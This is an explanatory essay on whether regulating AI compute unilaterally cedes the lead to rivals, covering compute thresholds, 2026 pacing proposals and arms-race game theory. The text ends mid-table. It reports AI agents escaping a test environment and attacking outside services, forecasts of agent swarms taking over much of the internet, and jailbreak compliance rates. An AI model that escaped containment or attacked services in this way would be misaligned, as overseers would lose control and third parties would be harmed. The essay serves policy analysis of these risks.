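# Does regulating AI compute alone hand the lead to rivals? The arms-race argument and the reply from chip supply chains

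## What is compute regulation, and what does it mean to adopt it alone?

Compute regulation is the use of law to govern the computing power, or "compute", behind artificial intelligence. Compute comes from AI chips, which are specialised processors such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series. A government may require companies to report their largest projects, limit the compute they use for certain purposes, hold back a finished system, or pause the largest projects. It regulates alone, or unilaterally, when its rivals have made no matching commitment. In late 2026 the question mostly concerns the United States and China, whose companies trail American ones.

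### Why governments reach for compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Large AI projects need so many of them that engineers count in powers of ten; 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion steps. For language models of the usual design, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

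Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. One Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 steps a second, and a well-run project gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32,000 chips three months.

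Training produces a model. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a customer or write code for the company's own researchers. The same chips can do both, so a data centre that serves customers this month can train a new model the next. A regulator therefore cannot determine how chips are being used just by counting them.

Data and algorithms matter to AI as much as compute does, but they are information. A copy costs almost nothing, and a researcher who changes jobs carries the ideas along. A chip sits in one building and draws electricity, and while one company uses it another cannot. Compute also comes in units, so a legislature can write a number into a statute, which nobody knows how to do for the quality of an algorithm. And the chips come from few makers. The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* finds significant leverage in this last fact,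 since frontier research, training and inference all depend on one very specific supply chain. (A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached.)

The compute threshold in the statute is still only a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what legislators care about. As algorithms improve, models reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, acknowledged this problem when it proposed a federal framework in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company wanted its compute threshold reviewed every year and eventually replaced by thresholds based on capability.

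### Four kinds of rule

How much a country gives up by regulating alone depends on what its rules require companies to do. The rules now in force or under discussion fall into four kinds, from least to most drastic.

Some compute regulation imposes duties that add cost. A company may train whatever it likes, as long as it tests, reports and submits to audits. So far, every compute threshold in the AI laws of the European Union, California and New York works this way.

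| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | Duties in force since August 2025; the Commission's power to fine since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; the heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
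| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP, with a similar revenue test | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

None of the three restricts how much compute a company may use. The threshold only determines which developers the duties apply to. Llama 3.1, for example, is above the European threshold and below the two American ones. Anthropic's June framework would set the federal threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but only for developers who also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator.

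**Caps on compute or its allocation.** The simplest cap would forbid any training run above a set number of FLOP. Another kind would limit how companies use the chips they own. Under one proposal in *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would keep their revenue, and auditors with deep access would check the split.

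Two loopholes need closing. A friendly customer could use the 70% to generate training data and sell it back, so companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customers' data. The 25% for safety is harder to police, because much research serves both safety and capability, and a regulator cannot easily tell them apart. AI Futures Project would have companies publish the code and results of this research, with limited exceptions, so a company that used its safety share for capability work would be funding work its competitors could use. Even so, the group assumes in its own modelling that the safety share produces as much capability progress as another 5% of compute.

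Under a **delay before release**, a company trains a model but waits before putting it to use. Anthropic voluntarily held back Claude Mythos, a model with a marked jump in hacking skill, from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, cites a later post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

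A law could delay a model's release to the public or its release to the company's own researchers. Delaying internal release matters more as models do more of the work of building their successors. AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days.

**A full pause.** If the allocation rule raises the customers' share to 100%, the cap becomes a pause, because chips must either serve existing models or stand idle. AI Futures Project treats this as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Engineers could still make inference more efficient, and companies might stockpile data for when training resumes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill for a permanent version, which would outlaw "superintelligent" AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls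 for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports.

The word "pacing", which dominated the debate in 2026, covers most of this range. It generally means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities, without necessarily stopping it. A 60-day wait and a 5% research ration both qualify, though they would reduce a country's lead by very different amounts.

### Rules at home and controls abroad

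All four kinds are domestic regulation, which binds the firms within a state's own jurisdiction. Export controls restrict what others can buy by legally limiting sales of chips, chipmaking equipment or related services to named countries or buyers. For a country in front, domestic limits reduce the lead somewhat, while export controls are meant to lengthen it.

A state can use both at once, and prominent American advocates of pacing want it to. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language account of his proposals, Amodei would pair domestic rules with chip export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also wants to combine preparations for pacing with tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them. Regulating "alone" therefore means regulating without the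 rival's agreement, and a state that does so can still use other means to hold the rival back.

Companies face a smaller version of the same problem. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off a training run by at least six weeks in late 2026, and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers seldom trail one another by more than a few months. Congress can remove the competitive disadvantage of caution among American companies by binding them all, but no legislature can bind both American and Chinese companies, and the arms-race argument depends on that limit.

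### How the question became urgent in 2026

Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly asked legislators for transparency, and it backed both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In June Amodei went further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with a government agency able to block any model that failed.

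In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress found that the letter rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that the option to pace is a good answer. It judged that the first has empirical support, though uncertain, and that the other two rest more on qualitative argument. It also fairly objected that "pacing" could mean almost anything. Its own version is to decide in advance which automated research would be dangerous, and to move compute and talent elsewhere only if companies cross that line.

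The letter asked for international tools but did not ask Washington to slow down by itself. AI Futures Project made that request about a week later. It argued that domestic rules could come first and grow into an international agreement, and that the government could impose a basic version of those rules with hardly any preparation.

Also in July, agents running on unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September, Amodei (2026) cited the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet.

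Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two would buy real progress on safety. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that somebody can check whether it keeps its commitments.
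2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult, and the third is diplomacy. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Trump refused. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the essay as well.

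The refusal was nearly total, but later that month the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence endorsed steps similar to embedded evaluators. Neither required anyone to slow down. OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and said that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

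*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. The first three mainly impose duties that add cost. Companies would assess risks when they begin training a frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models, and regulators could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would also have to admit embedded evaluators. The fourth principle is the 60-to-90-day delay, during which companies could not use a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could lengthen the delay.

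Under the fifth principle, pacing, the law could either cap the compute that companies devote to new capabilities or block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers the threshold and would leave the exact figure to a qualified agency. A capability threshold is not a compute cap, but the difference matters little for the arms-race argument because a rival stands to gain time under either rule.

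Amodei ruled out a halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. He also reported that Anthropic had voluntarily moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for capability research. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic's stock-market filing had already disclosed a delay in October. This does not show that Anthropic invented the delay, but outsiders cannot give credit for restraint they cannot see, which is why Amodei put evaluators first in September.

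OpenAI answered within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would loosen as safeguards improve. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

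Criticism came from both sides. Casar repeated that only a ban would be enough. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of writing rules to hobble its competitors. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the accusation resurfaced in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked. One dispute was over whether federal rules would override state laws such as SB 53. In his November essay, Amodei says he wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can add to.

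None of the five principles depends on a Chinese commitment, so adopting all five would be fully unilateral regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who thinks the plan is too weak, summarises Amodei as replying to the worry about China that the United States has other ways to restrain its rival and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

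## What is the strongest argument that regulating alone hands the lead to rivals?

The worry about China that Amodei was answering is simple. If the United States slows its own AI companies and China does not, China will take the lead, and the world will be worse off than with no rule at all. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. The rule materially slows AI development in the country that adopts it.
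2. The rival keeps advancing at about its old speed.
3. The gap between them is small enough for the rival to overtake.
4. If the rival did overtake, the harm would be great or hard to undo.
5. The rule brings no benefit large enough to outweigh that harm.

A critic has to defeat only one premise. But most of them are matters of degree, so the dispute usually comes down to a comparison:

added chance that the rival overtakes × harm if it does > benefit of the rule

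When the left side is larger, the country should not adopt the rule. The added chance depends on three facts: how much the rule slows the leader, whether the rival keeps its speed, and how many months separate the two. Evidence could in principle settle all three, but it hasn't yet. The harm and the benefit are also partly factual, since researchers can study whether a lead tends to grow and whether extra time makes AI safer. But how much worse a Chinese lead would be than an American one also depends on one's values.

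The argument's strength also depends on the kind of rule. It is very weak against California's SB 53, because that law takes little time away from development, but much stronger against a rule that limits capability research to 5% of compute.

### Who makes the argument

Politicians usually state only part of the argument. David Sacks came closest to stating all of it in June 2026, when he warned on television against "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said that such an agency could lose America the race, that the American lead was only six to nine months, so "every month counts", and that there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe.

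Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given the starkest warning about losing the AI race. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said on September 8, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He indicated that America's large defence budget would then fail to protect the country. Five days later, Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". He also accused unnamed "negative forces" of "bringing up things that won't happen", AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports.

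House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on the same day, though Amodei had not asked for one. His reason was that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). On September 15 he repeated that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium, with "serious national security implications for every American family", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

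In these statements, none of the four men explains how a lead of a few months would decide so much. The four men also do not oppose all restraint. Trump and Johnson allowed for some guardrails. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told a House committee the administration wanted both innovation and safeguards, but added that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this".

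Johnson even said companies should slow down if they want to, and so did Sacks, who now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), a conservative commentary, reproduces the post in which he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", since their two companies are the frontier and don't need anyone's permission.

This is hard to reconcile with his position in June. If every month counts, a month's delay matters as much when Anthropic and OpenAI choose it as when Congress imposes it. Sacks could answer that a company can resume as soon as China catches up, while Congress would first have to repeal a law. His other complaint, that the two companies want rules to police weaker competitors, does not depend on whether China has an AI industry.

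The record so far does not support Sacks much either. In July he argued for light regulation as the way to stay ahead. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *An open letter to David Sacks*, agreeing that China was closing the gap but denying that too much American regulation was the reason. SB 53, the American law then in force for frontier developers, was too light to explain why the gap narrowed.

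### Stronger than the slogans

A better argument starts from the safety worries themselves. Suppose that advanced AI really could escape its makers' control. If the careful country slows down and the careless one does not, the careless one may build the dangerous systems first, and the slowdown will have made a disaster more likely. Amodei accepts this. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a newsletter essay critical of the race argument, quotes him as writing that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend.)

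Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, presents evidence for the claim in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. The paper reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so users can remove any safeguards.

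The jailbreak test measures whether a model refuses bad requests, not whether its developer can keep it under control. American developers have a poor record on control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models, and Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

China also regulates AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, note that every public-facing AI service there must pass a security assessment and file with the state regulator before release. Over 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. Filing does not prevent jailbreaks, so Chinese safeguards against misuse may well be weaker. But none of this evidence shows that a Chinese developer in the lead would be more likely to lose control of its systems.

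**Bargaining power.** A state that leads in AI can offer to hold back if its rival accepts limits too. If it restrains itself alone and falls behind, it could lose the leverage it needs to win limits on both sides, because the new leader would have little reason to wait. Anthropic similarly argues that safety talks with China have the best prospects while the United States keeps a large advantage.

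Some advocates of restraint accept the premise. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and wants governments to preserve the ability to halt AI development. Yet he writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a state which slows down alone "risks falling behind rivals". He concludes that lasting restraint of almost any kind requires verification, meaning that each side can check whether the other is keeping to the limits. While the officials treat the danger of falling behind as a reason to keep going, Barnett
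 treats it as a reason to prepare for an agreement now, when the preparations are still fairly cheap.

A large lead can also make an agreement harder to get. Equal limits on both sides would keep China in second place, and Beijing may refuse them for that reason. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who believe that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate are trying to contain China.

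Even if China were willing to make a deal, it might cheat. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks a broad deal on the pace of AI would give each side an enormous incentive to defect. But a country that acts first can still get an agreement later. The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, three years before countries began signing a treaty against them.

If regulation drives investors, researchers and customers abroad, they may not come back when Congress repeals it. A slowdown meant to last a year could then weaken the country for much longer.

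The closest evidence concerns customers. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model and advertised access without borders. The department reversed the ban on Fable 5, but Graylin and Rosenwasser think the loss of trust has outlasted it. They also cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo, in which over two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. These researchers could presumably move again for work.

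But the June order was an export control on finished models that cut customers off overnight, whereas a cap on training would leave them with the models they already use. Graylin and Rosenwasser don't say how many customers left because of the order and stayed away. They report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But most of that period came before the order, and the Chinese models are also much cheaper.

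Their European example is not decisive either. They grant that heavy-handed rules can make a fast-moving field rigid, and they point out that Europe has almost no frontier companies. But they also blame a shortage of venture capital, and the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when American companies were already well ahead. A compute rule could cause lasting losses, but so far the case for that rests on analogy.

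### Does a lead of months become lasting dominance?

Anthropic supplies the steps that the politicians leave out. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to grow into "a durable lead in AI itself", and expects that lead to spread into military power:

1. A country with more compute can run more experiments, so its researchers find more improvements to their algorithms.
2. Models take over more of this research, and better models help to build better successors.
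3. The same models speed up work on semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, which widens the lead across other technologies that matter for national security.
4. A government that controls a new capability, such as coordinating swarms of drones, can put it into the field within weeks.

The process starts with chips, so it is a weaker reason to fear a brief Chinese lead. A rival with far fewer chips might overtake a country that capped its own training. But that country would still have its chips, so once it resumed, it could run more experiments than the rival and should catch up.

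The fear makes more sense if the cap lasts for years, since chips used to serve customers are not being used for research, or if China acquires many more chips in the meantime. It also makes sense if AI starts improving itself so quickly that having the better model for a few months matters more than a shortage of chips. This part of the argument is a forecast, because nobody has yet observed a lead compound in that way between countries.

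Anthropic does not predict a final victory either. It describes an ongoing contest, warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That is a much weaker claim than "whoever wins AI wins". Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that one nation could keep the economic gains even if it were ahead, because competition and open models spread those gains to everyone. That may become less true, as Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

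Bauschard argues that a lead in AI matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting it mount attacks that the victim cannot detect, counter or recover from. One country may have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. A country with the better model would also still need minerals, factories and trained engineers to build drones.

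Hacking is probably the best answer to him, because it needs no factories. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself. Anthropic says access to the model let the developers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. A few months' lead can therefore matter a great deal. The advantage may not last, though, since defenders patch their software and the other side eventually builds a similar model. It would have lasting effects mainly if the leader used those months to do serious damage.

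Nuclear weapons limit what even a large lead in AI can achieve. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) debate this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, where artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. In that volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its behaviour or disconnect its systems from networks. So even a country with a massive lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a rival with comparable nuclear forces.

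If Fearon is right, Bessent exaggerates when he says there would be "no day after tomorrow". But even without conquest, a China that led in AI could hack infrastructure, pressure neighbours that have no nuclear weapons, and export its tools of surveillance and repression. Fearon worries more about AI that helps individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. That danger grows as capabilities spread, whichever country leads.

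Beliefs may matter more than the real balance of power. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that fear of a disarming strike could lead a government to attack first, even if the strike would never have worked. Bauschard applies this to China, which could see an overwhelming American lead as a "closing window" and move against Taiwan or American AI projects before the lead became durable. The United States would then have provoked the conflict it was trying to deter. By the same reasoning, an American president who believed Bessent would have a strong motive to attack China if it were about to pull away.

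Sarah Kreps, also in the volume, uses this concern to argue for speed. She thinks miscalculation is most likely during the long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. If so, slowing down would prolong the danger. But her argument depends on transparency as well as speed, and the volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely.

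### Is a lead worth having if the winner cannot control its AI?

Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. If nobody can control them, it hardly matters which country builds them first. Defenders of the race can reply that control is a matter of probability and that American companies are more likely to keep it.

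An invented example shows how much depends on those probabilities. Suppose that the United States would run a 10% risk of losing control at full speed and a 5% risk if it slowed down, while China in the lead would run a 20% risk. If slowing down gives China a one-in-five chance of overtaking, the total risk is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

and slowing down is still safer. It stops being safer once China's chance of overtaking exceeds one in three. If China would run only the same 10% risk as an American leader at full speed, slowing down is safer unless China is certain to overtake.

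The example leaves out the political harm of a Chinese lead, which would strengthen the case against regulating alone. It also treats China's caution as fixed, whereas in models of arms races each side responds to the other. Still, it shows that a rival's carelessness isn't enough to make a rule do more harm than good, because the rival must also be fairly likely to overtake.

A lead, moreover, does nothing for safety if the leader goes at full speed however far ahead it is. The leader has to be willing to give up some of its lead and use that time to make AI safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security. Anthropic agrees that a close race would make companies rush their releases and governments reluctant to regulate. This is a good reason to want a longer lead and to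 fear any rule that shortens it too much.

Some harm from going too fast may also be permanent. Barnett notes that a company that has trained a catastrophically dangerous model may be unable to prove to other states that it has deleted every copy. Opponents of unilateral rules stress that a lost lead could be impossible to recover, and they should give the same weight to a dangerous model that nobody can reliably take back.

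Later events also weakened Sacks's claim that there was little evidence of danger. He made it in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Opponents can fairly answer that the attack did little economic damage and that the far worse one Amodei fears is only a forecast. By September Sacks himself was less certain and wrote that he could not see what the companies saw in their laboratories.

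A harder problem for Amodei is that one country may not be able to gain enough time by itself. He wants an extra year or two for safety work, but he also holds, as Kumari reports, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Sacks estimates that lead at six to nine months, so the United States could use up all of it and still gain less than a year.

Amodei would therefore widen the lead through export controls, which he pairs with domestic rules, and through measures against chip smuggling and model theft. He thinks these steps could widen it over the next three to five years. If most of the gain comes late in that period, it will not provide more time to deal with the swarm of agents he fears within a year.

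## What do models of arms races say about when a leader can afford restraint?

Officials who warn against slowing down usually assume that China will race whatever the United States does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to test that assumption. The modeller lists each side's options, scores every outcome for each side, and looks for outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call such a stable outcome a Nash equilibrium.

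### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other side also shows it, and races only if it expects the other to race.

The same rivalry can be either game, depending on how dangerous the technology is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, illustrates this with a simple example. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth 1, and losing to such an AI is worth −1. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The winner may lose control of its AI, and suppose that this outcome is worth −9 to both sides. With a 5% chance of losing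 control, a country that races alone gets 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 on average. The full results are below, with the American figure first.

| 5% chance of losing control | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
| **US races** | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

At 20%, the figures change:

| 20% chance of losing control | China restrains itself | China races |
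|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 0, 0 | −2.60, −1.00 |
| **US races** | −1.00, −2.60 | −1.80, −1.80 |

At 5%, the United States gains by racing if China holds back (0.50 against 0) and also if China races (−0.45 against −1.40). This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, racing against a restrained rival brings −1.00, so neither side wants to break a pause that the other is keeping. But racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, and two suspicious governments could get stuck there. The game changes at

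value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of catastrophe) = 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this formula to dispute the commentator Hunter Ash's claim that mutual restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The threshold is 50% only for someone who thinks catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good.

The self-handicapping argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the rival will keep advancing whatever the leader does, so a leader that limits itself lets the rival gain on it. In an assurance game, the rival's best reply to restraint is restraint, so a country that limits itself first, publicly and in a way that is hard to reverse, gives its rival a reason to follow.

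Restraint makes sense only if both governments see the danger, though. If Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing puts it at 5%, China will race regardless, and the United States does better by racing too (a payoff of −1.80 rather than −2.60). So the officials' argument can hold even when the danger is real, if the Chinese government does not believe it is.

The post also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Its writer concedes in the comments that if the loser's AI can cause one too, restraint may be the best choice even when the rival races, because joining the race would add a second source of danger.

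Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles, partly because their models give countries different options. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that exactly one of two countries is certain to build AGI. Each country chooses only between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. They conclude that countries tend to race while the gains from being first exceed the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are larger, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

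Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the hawks' belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race to build it would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, and that states which care about survival therefore face a trust dilemma.

People who see little danger in racing are describing a third game, which game theorists call deadlock. If racing is nearly harmless, both sides may prefer it to a joint pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs of this kind for each round of play. Without any risk of disaster, two players who always chose the unsafe option would expect 68 points each, and two who always chose the safe one would expect 59. But the risk built up over the rounds, and once the total exceeded about 13%, the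 safe pair would expect the higher score. When Sacks played down the danger in June, he was in effect saying that the risk was still below a threshold of this kind.

### How rivals trade safety for speed

Countries can also choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model around that choice, and much later work starts from it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random, and each picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

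score = capability − safety level

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team's safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

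Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. To overtake a leader that is ahead by some margin, the second team must set its own safety level below the leader's by at least that margin. Winning that way is worth the leader's safety level minus the margin. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) times the leader's safety level. The second team stays put if the second figure is at least as large as the first, and the leader can therefore afford

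safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

A lead of 1 is as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. With an enmity of 0.6, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 allows total safety. So a lead allows full restraint when it is large compared with how much the two sides dread each other's success, and reducing the enmity works as well as lengthening the lead.

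The best-known result concerns information. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.6 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 21% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 27% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows nothing about its position can expect only a small gain from being a little less careful. A leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. A leader that knows it is far ahead can take full precautions, but safety has an upper limit, so the added safety in these races doesn't offset the added risk in close ones. Armstrong and colleagues found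 that ignorance of all capabilities was always safest. Knowing only one's own capability was not always safer than knowing everybody's, and the order could reverse when enmity was low and precautions slowed teams a lot.

This is not an argument against inspection, because the teams choose only once and make no promises that anyone would need to check. The table also covers only fairly high levels of enmity. A government that feared extinction far more than it feared Chinese leadership would have lower enmity and take more care than the table suggests.

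### When the leader pauses and the laggard sprints

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the cost of catastrophe a number of its own. Their preprint, which has not been through peer review, comes from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Four parameters determine what they do:

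- **The capability gap** is how far the frontrunner is ahead in compute, research and wealth combined.
- **The winner's advantage** runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes all.
- **The cost of losing control** is measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1, and can be far greater than that.
- **Technological uncertainty** is doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. The more there is, the less a given gap decides who wins.

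A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses and still wins has no such risk. The combinations produce four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, both prefer a joint pause but each fears the other will break it, which makes it an assurance game. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races.

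The formulas in the preprint's appendix show where each world begins. The table uses the highest value for the winner's advantage and low uncertainty. Its last column is for a leader that would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| World | Cost of losing control if evenly matched | Cost of losing control with a clear leader |
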